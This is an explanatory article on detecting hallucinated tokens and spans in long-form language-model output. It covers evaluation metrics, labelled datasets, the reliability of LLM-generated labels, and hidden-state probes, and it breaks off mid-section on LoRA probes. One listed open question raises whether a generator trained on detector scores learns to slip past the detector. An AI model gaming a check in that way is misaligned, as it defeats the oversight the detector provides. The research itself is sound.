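# Detecting Hallucinations Token by Token in Long-Form Text

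## What it means to detect a hallucination token by token

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported passage in a language model's output. Token-level hallucination detection marks which words of an output are wrong, rather than judging the output as a whole. It matters most for long answers, such as a biography or a reply to a medical question, where a model often gets most details right and invents a few.

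Token-by-token detection takes its name from the way a language model writes. The model splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token. This is a vector, often thousands of numbers long, that encodes information about the token in its context. The model uses the latest token's top-layer hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. So it may write "1931" in two steps, "19" and then "31". Each step produces hidden states, a probability for the chosen token, and attention weights, which record how much weight the model gave each earlier token. A detector can use any of these, or only the text.

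### Why one verdict per answer is not enough

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The average biography has about 120 labelled units, 15% of them hallucinated. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right but the town is wrong. Labelling such a biography "false" as a whole would be accurate but nearly useless, because the reader would have to either discard about a hundred correct details or check every detail.

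It would also be nearly constant. If a model had only a 2% chance of getting each detail wrong, independently of the others, 91% of biographies with 120 details would contain at least one error. A detector that marks spans (runs of consecutive tokens) lets an editor keep the supported text and repair the rest. Huang and Lane (2026) make this case for span-level detection in *SHAM-Bench*.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong about a source

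*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination is false or unsupported when checked against real-world facts, while a faithfulness hallucination contradicts or goes beyond a document the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article reports that the regulator rejected it.

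A summary's faithfulness to its source is separate from its factual accuracy. If the article had wrongly printed 2018, a summary that copied the year would be faithful but false, while one that silently corrected it would be true but unfaithful. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, therefore treats support from a source and agreement with world knowledge as separate properties. However, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", which removes the distinction. The distinction affects how a detector works, because a faithfulness detector can compare the answer with a document, whereas a factual one has to rely on information that a model has learned or can look up.

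### During writing or afterwards

A streaming detector scores each token from the text so far. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) outlines a procedure that uses the hidden states the generator (the model writing the text) has already computed for each new token. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, converts these states into a risk score before the system commits the token to its output. A post-hoc detector runs after the text is finished. The post-hoc systems that need more computation split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

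A detector can score every token without streaming, that is, without scoring each token as it is generated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model trained to take a question and a completed answer and return a score between 0 and 1 for each token. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector that reads the answer in both directions, so its score for one word depends partly on the words that follow.

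### Why entities fit tokens and relations do not

An entity, such as a name, date, place or citation, occupies a specific run of tokens, and a checker can look it up as soon as it is complete. Obeso and colleagues chose entities for that reason. A pipeline that checks claims must extract them first. To check the town in the example above, it writes "He was born in Ramos Mejia", a sentence that appears nowhere in the original. Someone must then decide which of the original tokens the verdict applies to.

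That decision becomes arbitrary when the error lies in a relation between real things. One span in the data of Obeso and colleagues reads "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are both real, but the link between them may be false. Labelling only the name would mark a real person's name as the error, while labelling the whole phrase would include many tokens that are harmless on their own. Their labelling system took the whole phrase. Such cases seem to be a minority, since the median span it extracted was 5 tokens long and nine in ten were no longer than 13.

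In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) use a convention to locate errors in relations. Their system breaks a sentence into subject–predicate–object facts that grow by small additions, checks each fact, and marks the newest addition when a fact fails. If the source mentions only China, the system accepts "cultivated in China", rejects "cultivated in northern China" and marks "northern". This works well when each fact builds on the previous one, but they acknowledge that it works less well when several parts of one fact are wrong together.

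### A worked biography

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist:

> Elna Marsk was born in Aarhus in 1931. She studied chemistry at Lund, joined Nordkem in 1958 and won the Holst Prize.

Suppose too that she was actually born in 1934 and studied at Uppsala, and that no Holst Prize exists. The rest of the text is correct. Lund is a real city, but it counts as wrong here because Obeso and colleagues count an entity as correct only if it is right in context. The text has 31 tokens, 16 of them inside eight entities, and each of those 16 takes its entity's label. The other 15, which are punctuation and words like "was" and "in", get the label "correct", and an imaginary detector gives each of them a score of 0.02.

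| Entity | Token scores | Label | Span-max | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elna Marsk | Elna 0.05, Mar 0.09, sk 0.08 | correct | 0.09 | no flag |
| Aarhus | Aar 0.62, hus 0.35 | correct | 0.62 | false alarm |
| 1931 | 19 0.10, 31 0.81 | hallucinated | 0.81 | hit |
| chemistry | chemistry 0.12 | correct | 0.12 | no flag |
| Lund | Lund 0.40 | hallucinated | 0.40 | miss |
| Nordkem | Nord 0.30, kem 0.22 | correct | 0.30 | no flag |
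| 1958 | 19 0.15, 58 0.45 | correct | 0.45 | no flag |
| Holst Prize | Hol 0.91, st 0.58, Prize 0.33 | hallucinated | 0.91 | hit |

The span-max rule gives an entity the highest score of any token in it, because an error can be confined to one token. In "1931", for example, the "19" is right and only the "31" is wrong. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores instead. Here, averaging would miss the error in "1931" by lowering its score to 0.455, but it would also remove the false alarm on "Aarhus" by lowering its score to 0.485.

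The detector therefore makes two hits, one false alarm and one miss. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 2 of 3. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector flags, also 2 of 3. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that the detector wrongly flags, 1 of 5, or 20%.

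All of these change with the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not. AUC equals the chance that a random hallucinated item scores above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The biography has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct entity. The hallucinated entity scores higher in 13 of them ("Lund" scores below "Aarhus" and "1958"), so the AUC is 0.87.

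Recall at 10% false positives is the detector's recall when the threshold is set to flag at most one in ten correct items. With five correct entities, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 20%, so the threshold has to rise above 0.62, where recall is still 2 of 3.

### What rarity does to a good score

Suppose a longer text contains 1,000 entities, 100 of them false, and a detector has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is about what Obeso and colleagues report for their best probes on long answers. The detector catches 70 of the false entities but also flags 90 of the 900 correct ones. Its precision is therefore 70 out of 160, or 44%, so more than half of the entities it flags are correct.

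If a share *p* of entities is false, precision is 0.7*p* ÷ (0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). At 15%, the share in the ChatGPT biographies, precision would be 55%. Newer generators make fewer errors, which lowers the precision of an unchanged detector. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), put incorrect claims at 4.5% for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main. Those figures count claims rather than entities and date from August 2025, but if they carried over, the same detector would have a precision of about 25% at the lower rate.

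The rarity of hallucinated words also makes plain accuracy a poor measure. Huang and Lane pooled several human-labelled datasets and found that the share of hallucinated words ranged from 3% in one set of summaries to 47% in another. On the 3% set, a detector that never flags anything is 97% accurate. Its F1 is zero because its recall is zero. But the baseline for F1 depends on the data, since flagging every word would score about 0.06 on the 3% set and about 0.64 on the 47% set.

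### Scores that cannot be compared

On the same test data, Itkin's detector has a token AUC of 0.845 and a token F1 of 0.242. Only 5.6% of the tokens in that data are hallucinated, so a detector can rank tokens well and still produce far more false alarms than correct detections at the 0.5 threshold Itkin uses.

The unit matters as much as the rarity. The imaginary detector's scores for Elna Marsk, without any change, produce all of these results:

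| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC over all tokens | 0.91 |
| AUC over entities, with span-max | 0.87 |
| F1 over entities, with span-max | 0.67 |
| Span F1, one shared token is enough | 0.67 |
| Token F1 | 0.60 |
| Span F1, counted in shared characters | 0.48 |
| Span F1, overlap of at least 0.75 | 0 |
| Span F1, exact boundaries | 0 |

Token AUC is highest because it gives credit for the easy task of ranking words like "was" and "in" below the errors. The span F1 rows treat adjacent flagged tokens as one span, which gives "Aar", "31" and "Holst". None of these has the exact boundaries of a hallucinated entity, so the exact-boundary F1 is zero. All four versions of span F1 are in current use. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, reports both the exact-boundary version and the one-shared-token version. *SOPO* (2026) counts shared characters. *ToolHACE* (2026)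 counts a match only when the text shared by the predicted and true spans is at least 75% of the text they cover together.

Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 under different measures called "span-level". They also scored human annotators against the majority of their colleagues, and the average was 0.65 on character F1 and 0.29 on exact-boundary F1. A low exact-boundary score may therefore reflect little more than disagreement about where an error starts and ends. Token F1, span F1 and entity AUC measure different things, so results on one can't be ranked against results on another.

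### Where the views part

Some researchers look for hallucinations in the generator's hidden states, on the theory that its internal computation differs when it hallucinates. Others would give the text to a separate model, which can compare it with a source or with its own knowledge and needs no access to the generator. A third group holds that attention and token uncertainty already indicate hallucination, because a hallucinating model draws less on its source or spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Sceptics answer that all these detectors measure confidence or familiarity rather than truth, and so miss errors that a model makes with confidence.

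They disagree on these questions:

- How far can anyone trust the labels, when a language model with web search, itself fallible, supplies many of them?
- How early can a detector catch an error? *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found the first token of a hallucinated span far easier to detect than the ones after it.
- Does a detector trained on one model work on another?
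- Does it still work on new subjects, new tasks and longer or shorter answers?
- What should a system do when the detector fires: stop, rewrite the passage, or look the fact up?
- Can a detector's scores train a generator to invent less, or does the generator learn to slip past the detector?

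## How tokens and spans get their labels

Training or testing a detector requires text in which the wrong words are labeled. Early researchers avoided most of this labeling by inserting the errors themselves. Others paid people to mark errors in model output, and language models now label several large datasets. Each method introduces its own kind of labeling mistake, which a detector trained on those labels can learn.

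### Planting errors in correct text

A program that corrupts a correct sentence can record which words it changed, so labelling the tokens takes almost no extra work. Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained an early token-level detector this way in 2021. They hid parts of a correct sentence, had a language model fill the gaps, and labelled the words that differed from the original as hallucinated. This can mislabel words, because a substitute may be just as true as the word it replaced. For HaDes, a 2022 benchmark, a language model replaced words in Wikipedia passages, and crowd workers then judged whether the changed words were hallucinations. For FAVA, a 2024 system that finds and edits errors, the developers had a language model insert set types of error, such as a wrong entity or an invented fact, into correct passages. They used those passages only for training and tested the system on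 natural model output that people had annotated.

Planted errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned the same small language model on several datasets and had it judge whole answers. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. HaluEval has a higher share of hallucinated answers (half, against about a third in the natural sets), which tends to raise F1 but can't explain a nearly perfect score. Style is a more likely explanation, because when Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, the requested errors stood apart from the correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them.

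Planting errors can also produce wrong labels. A model asked to hallucinate may accidentally write something true, and the text labeled correct may contain errors that nobody planted.

### People marking spans

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people annotate natural output instead. The dataset covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the generator must answer from documents it is given, so the labels record whether a response is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. Six generators (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each received 2,965 inputs, producing 17,790 responses in total.

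| Task | Responses | Share with a hallucination | Hallucinated spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions from three web passages | 5,934 | 29% | 2,927 |
| Describing a business from structured data and reviews | 6,198 | 69% | 9,290 |
| Summarising news | 5,658 | 30% | 2,072 |
| All | 17,790 | 43% | 14,289 |

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields. They saw the source beside all six responses, highlighted each hallucinated span and labeled its type. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless content adds something the source does not support. Either can be evident or subtle. Baseless content was more common, especially in question answering.

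In one of their examples, a web passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and between weeks 24 and 30 for the best pictures. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotator marked that whole phrase as an evident conflict. The only error is giving the wider range for the best pictures, but every token in the phrase is labeled as hallucinated, including "of" and "the".

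Itkin labeled a word as hallucinated when more than half of its characters fell inside a span, which made 5.6% of tokens positive. The positive tokens come in runs with a median length of five. After a hallucinated token, the next one is hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct token.

Some labels follow conventions that a user may not share. Niu and colleagues labeled true statements as hallucinated if the source did not contain them, for example that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also labeled a statement as hallucinated if the generator had read an empty data field as "no". Both kinds carry an extra tag, so researchers can exclude them, and probably should if they want a detector of false statements.

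Two people labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. A third review followed when they differed considerably.

The composition of the data matters as much as the quality of the labels. The two GPT models produced only 7% of the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, so the dataset mostly records errors that Llama 2 and Mistral 7B made in 2023. Almost two thirds of the spans come from the business descriptions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed that a detector can score almost as well as a published one by using that imbalance alone. For the smallest Llama 2 model, 86% of business descriptions contain a hallucination, against 52% of answers and 46% of summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else reaches a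 response-level AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the model's internals, reached between 0.73 and 0.75. Scoring each task separately avoids the problem, and Niu and colleagues reported their scores that way.

### What the annotators missed

Later reviews found many more errors in the same responses. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two relabelled versions. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the test responses, and the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five responses to two per response. Yu and colleagues then built RAGTruth-Enhance from the full test set of about 2,700 responses. They first compared a language model's judgements with the original labels and found disagreements on 1,546 responses. Two of the researchers reviewed those responses, which led to 1.68 times as many hallucination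 cases as before.

A tenfold increase is too large for annotator fatigue alone to explain. The second group probably also applied a stricter standard and marked shorter spans. RAGTruth-Enhance may have its own bias, because the people who relabelled the data also built a detector that they tested on the new labels. They checked only 70 of the responses where the language model agreed with the original labels, though the labels were correct in over 98% of those. Even so, precision measured on the original RAGTruth is likely to be too low, because correctly marking an error that the first annotators missed counts as a false alarm.

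Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with long documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. So they collected up to six votes per sentence.

### Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA

Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA both extend span labels to 14 languages, but with different labellers. For Mu-SHROOM, made for a public competition in 2025, several human annotators highlighted the hallucinated characters in each answer. The organisers published soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each character, and hard labels, which count a character as hallucinated if more than half of them marked it. The soft labels therefore preserve disagreement among annotators. Human labelling is laborious, so the dataset is small, with 204 labelled answers in the English part.

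PsiloQA was built automatically, with a method that scales easily. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, a range of models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the spans in their answers that conflicted with the reference answer and the passage. The English part that Itkin used has about 7,000 examples from 11 generators, and 53% of its tokens are hallucinated, nearly ten times the share in RAGTruth. The share is high because models get a lot wrong when they answer obscure questions from memory, and one error can fill most of a short answer. A threshold that suits one of these datasets will therefore work badly on the other.

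### Language models as labellers

Other researchers use a language model to expand existing datasets. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer generators and uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to mark the unsupported spans. In a manual check, most of the flagged spans were errors. The model rarely missed a clear error, and its main fault was flagging too much, particularly in list-like answers.

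*CORTEX* (2026) starts from HalluRAG, in which GPT-4o judged whole sentences, and marks every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the biography of Elna Marsk, both sentences contain an error, so this rule would mark all 31 tokens as hallucinated, although only 6 belong to a false entity. Such labels give a detector little training signal for singling out the wrong date. Some other teams combine the verdicts of several critic models, while others use no token labels and learn token scores from verdicts on whole responses.

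All of these labellers had a source or reference answer to compare with. Open questions have neither, so the labeller has to find the evidence.

### Labelling by web search

Obeso and colleagues made the largest effort of this kind. They took the idea of labeling entities from HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues' set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which was far too small to train on. Obeso and colleagues' pipeline has five steps.

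1. **Write prompts that invite detail.** They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. For most of it, a language model listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions on each. The rest consists of 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 research questions that ask for references, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. Each prompt ends with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible.
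2. **Generate answers.** Five open-weight models answered, at a low temperature (which makes a model favour its likeliest tokens) and with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. The two Llama models supplied 8,000 training answers each, and the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models 2,000 each.
3. **Extract and search.** Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, received the prompt and the answer. It copied out each entity word for word, looked for evidence and returned a list with a verdict and a short note on each.
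4. **Reduce three verdicts to two.** Claude could answer "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted both of the last two as hallucinated.
5. **Map the verdicts back to tokens.** They searched for each extracted span in the original answer and discarded it if they couldn't match it. Every token in a matched span took the span's label, and all remaining tokens counted as correct.

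The matching in step 5 also removes spans that the labeller, Claude, hallucinated. Claude occasionally returned a verdict on text that was not in the answer, in one case an investment by a firm that the answer never mentioned. Matching can't correct a wrong verdict on a span that is in the answer.

Step 4 matters more for what a detector learns. Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to ignore small technicalities and look for clear fabrications, but also to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" over guessing. The label therefore partly measures how well documented a fact is, and a true fact that is hard to find online can get the same label as an invented one.

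Obeso and colleagues used prompts about famous court cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones, and a refusal contains nothing to label. They also removed outright refusals from the biographies. The data therefore consist mostly of attempted answers, with few examples of a model admitting that it doesn't know.

Most of the extracted spans are entities in the usual sense. When Obeso and colleagues ran a standard entity tagger over the spans from one model, the most common types were dates, people and organisations. They had told Claude to extract only the name or number itself, but it sometimes extracted longer phrases. A random sample of 50 spans includes "four children together", "1667, Leibniz traveled to Paris" and a 20-word clause on how a company tracks its costs. The longer spans often come from suspected errors in a relation, like the one about Senator Jackson.

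### How accurate the labels are

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in three ways. In the most direct check, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 42 (84%). With so few spans, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92%. The check covers only spans that Claude extracted, so it can't be used to find errors in the rest of the text.

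To measure those, they had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then insert subtle mistakes, such as a wrong date or a quotation attributed to the wrong person. The pipeline found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors planted in 100 texts. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from the unchanged parts. It correctly classified every planted error it extracted, so the 175 it missed were all spans it never extracted.

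Those misses count as correct tokens in training. To reduce their effect, Obeso and colleagues gave tokens inside labelled spans ten times the weight of other tokens, so the penalty is small when a probe gives a high score to an error that Claude overlooked.

For the last check, the larger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers. The probes' AUC was slightly higher against its labels, rising from 0.910 to 0.923 for the probe on the smaller Llama model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the probe on the larger one. The labels evidently don't depend on the quirks of one model. But the two labellers come from the same company and generation, and may well make many of the same mistakes.

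### What the error rates imply for the scores

Obeso and colleagues' probes score about 0.90 against the pipeline's labels, which is surprisingly high given how many of the labels may be wrong. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, combines their two error rates with an assumed share of false entities.

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. The labeller flags 80.6% of the false entities (161) and 15.8% of the 800 correct ones (126) as hallucinated, so only 56% of its 287 "hallucinated" labels are right.

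Now take a perfect detector that answers yes for every false entity and no for every correct one, and score it against these labels. Its measured recall is the share of positive labels that are right, or PPV. Its measured false positive rate is the share of negative labels that are wrong, which is 1 − NPV, where NPV is the share of negative labels that are right. The AUC of a yes-or-no detector is 0.5 + (recall − false positive rate)/2, so here

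AUC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1)/2.

If the labeller had marked the 39 errors it missed as "supported", NPV would be 674 out of 713, or 94.5%, and the perfect detector would score 0.75. On that assumption, the detector's AUC can't exceed about 0.82, whatever share of the entities is false.

However, the planted-error test suggests that the labeller gives no verdict on errors it misses. Obeso and colleagues score only extracted entities, so these errors would drop out of the test. NPV would then be 1, and the formula would become 0.5 + PPV/2, which gives 0.78. The table shows both versions, assuming that the labeller extracts every correct entity.

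| False entities per 1,000 | Share of "hallucinated" labels that are right | Perfect detector's AUC if misses count as "supported" | Perfect detector's AUC if misses drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 77% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Even in the more generous version, a perfect detector reaches 0.90 only if about 44% of all entities are false. In the ChatGPT biographies, 15% were false. The share is probably higher for small open models that have to supply as much detail as possible, but 44% would be a lot, particularly for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose probe also scores 0.90.

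If the labeller's mistakes were random, no detector could beat this limit. So unless the share of false entities really is that high, either the labeller makes fewer mistakes on natural text than it did in the test, or its mistakes follow a pattern that the probes have learned.

### Cleaner labels or a shared bias

The test arguably overcounts false alarms. It put about nine errors into each text, and an entity counts as correct only if it is right in context. Changing "Nordkem" to another company in the biography of Elna Marsk would leave "1958" untouched, but 1958 would no longer be the year she joined the company named in the sentence. It would be reasonable to flag "1958", but the test would count that as a false alarm.

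The human check only weakly supports this. With 200 false entities per 1,000, the error rates from the test imply that 87% of the labels on extracted entities are right, close to the 84% agreement in the check. For a perfect detector to reach 0.90 there, the labeller could flag only about 5% of correct entities and would have to get 96% of its labels right. That 96% is outside the 71% to 92% interval, unless the human was wrong in some of the disagreements. Obeso and colleagues also expect the pipeline to do worse on natural text, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify.

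The other explanation is that the probes have learned the labeller's habits. If Claude tends to reject true facts that are hard to find, and the generator's hidden states reflect how familiar an entity is, then a probe could plausibly predict Claude's wrong verdicts along with the right ones. Chen and colleagues measured how much a shared habit can add to a score. They had a language model label answers, then tested the same model as a detector, with three worked examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.93 against its own earlier labels but 0.69 against human ones. The gap was much smaller for a detector they had fine-tuned on human labels, which scored 0.71 against the model's labels and 0.66 against the human ones. The first result is an extreme case because the labeller and detector were nearly identical. A probe on Llama is not a copy of Claude, though it was trained on Claude's verdicts.

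Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on trivia questions, where the labels come from known answers and not from web search. Probes trained only on the long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on trivia. The trivia test was easy, because it kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, but a probe that had learned only Claude's habits would still not do this well.

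The probes probably detect real errors and also predict some of Claude's false alarms. The 0.90 therefore measures agreement with Claude's labels, and accuracy against the truth could be higher or lower. This also favours the probes in comparisons with methods such as token entropy, which isn't trained on Claude's labels and so can't gain from matching its errors. Scoring the probes against human labels for several hundred entities from natural answers would largely show how much of their performance comes from detecting real errors.

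## First view: the generator's hidden states show when it is fabricating

When a language model writes that someone was "born in Aarhus", it may have learned the birthplace in training, or it may be producing a plausible city without having learned one. The first view is that the model's hidden states differ between these two cases, and that a small classifier can detect the difference while the model writes.

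Much of this difference is not visible in the text itself. Token probabilities are more informative, but a probability can be low because the model is unsure of a fact or because several phrasings would do equally well. A hidden state has thousands of components, enough to represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One reason to think it does is that developers train chat models to decline questions they can't answer, and a model could hardly learn this unless its computation distinguished those questions from the rest. Obtaining the signal also takes little extra computation, because the generator has to compute its hidden states anyway.

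### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then decomposed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, is inactive on most tokens.

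For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities, and looked for features that separated the two in all four categories. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. One is active on known entities such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another is active on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

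To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers altered them in the 2-billion-parameter chat model and asked it about unknown entities. The unmodified model refused some of these questions. Adding the "unknown" direction to its hidden states made it refuse almost every time, and changing its weights so that it could no longer add that direction itself made it refuse much less often. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer instead of refusing. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the modified one made up an answer.

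The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is a large intervention. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The weight change is more convincing because it adds nothing to the model.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy attributes from an entity's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads give the name less weight when the entity is unknown, and adding the "unknown" direction lowered that weight even for known entities.

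All this supports the premise of the view, but a model could recognise Elna Marsk, the chemist in the worked biography, and still get details wrong, such as writing 1931 for 1934. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to an error detector with a different feature, which they read just before the model started its answer. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73, which is respectable for a single direction, but it gives only one number per question. Marking the wrong words takes a classifier trained on individual tokens.

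### Span probes on source-based tasks

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had already trained classifiers of this kind for faithfulness errors. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make each output faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it.

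The simplest probe was a weighted sum of one hidden state, passed through a sigmoid. The pooling probe took a learned weighted average of all the hidden states in the response so far. CH-Wang and colleagues also combined probes from every layer. The table gives F1 over spans, with partial credit for partial overlap.

| Method | News summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
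| Linear probe, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Pooling probes, all layers | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Expert annotator | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The conversation scores mean little because guessing already reaches 0.75. On the other two tasks, the probes score far above guessing and match or beat the expert. The expert scored low on summaries partly because it is hard to check a sentence against a long article. The probes also had the advantage of training on thousands of labels from the same annotators who labeled the test set, so they could learn those annotators' conventions.

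The signal was present almost everywhere in the network, and probes reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4. But a probe trained on one task did poorly on the others. CH-Wang and colleagues thought each probe might have overfitted to its own dataset, in which case more varied training data would help. They also considered it possible that no consistent hallucination signal exists.

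### The linear probe

Obeso and colleagues applied the same simple form to factual errors in long answers, with far more training data. For each token, their linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the token's hidden state, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned number, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction of w. The value of p is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2.

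They attached the probe about 95% of the way up the network, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe adds negligible computation. In the larger model a hidden state has 8,192 components, so the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 70 billion to produce the token.

A linear probe might work better on an earlier layer than on this late one. The entity features in Gemma were clearest in the middle layers, and probes on Llama 2 13B generally performed best between layers 10 and 20 of 40. A late layer makes more sense for the LoRA probes described below, which can adjust all the layers before the one they read.

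### Why "born in 2002" needs its own loss

Suppose that the labeller has marked the whole phrase "born in 2002" as hallucinated, although only the last token, "02", is wrong, and compare two probes:

| | born | in | 20 | 02 | Token-wise loss | Span-max loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| Probe B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.51 |

Both losses use binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "correct". The token-wise loss sums this over all four tokens. It is lower for Probe B, which flags "born" and "in" although neither is wrong. The span-max loss uses only the highest score in the span, so it is lower for Probe A, which detects the error. For a correct span, the span-max loss is low only if every token scores low.

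The span-max loss has a weakness at the start of training. It adjusts one token per span, and an untrained probe may happen to give its highest score to "in". The token-wise loss is cruder, but it corrects every token at once. Obeso and colleagues therefore shift gradually from one to the other:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted token-wise loss) + ω × (span-max loss),

with ω rising from 0 to 1 during training.

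Most tokens in a long answer lie outside any entity and are easy to classify as correct, so a probe could get a low loss by giving every token a low score. To counteract this, the first term gives tokens inside labelled spans ten times the weight of other tokens. This weighting also softens the effect of errors the labeller missed.

The schedule reduces the weight of the token-wise term to zero by the end of training, and tokens outside entities appear only in that term. A probe could therefore begin to flag ordinary words late in training. This wouldn't change its AUC in the main results, because the long-form tests score only labelled entities, but a reader who sees every high-scoring word highlighted would notice.

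### LoRA probes

A linear probe classifies the hidden states as they are, while a LoRA probe also changes the network that computes them to make them easier to classify. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Obeso and colleagues put these adapters in every layer below the probe and trained them together with the probe's own parameters, w and b.

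If the system writes with the adapted network, the adapters alter what it writes as well as what the probe can detect. So Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × (probe loss) + λ × (penalty).

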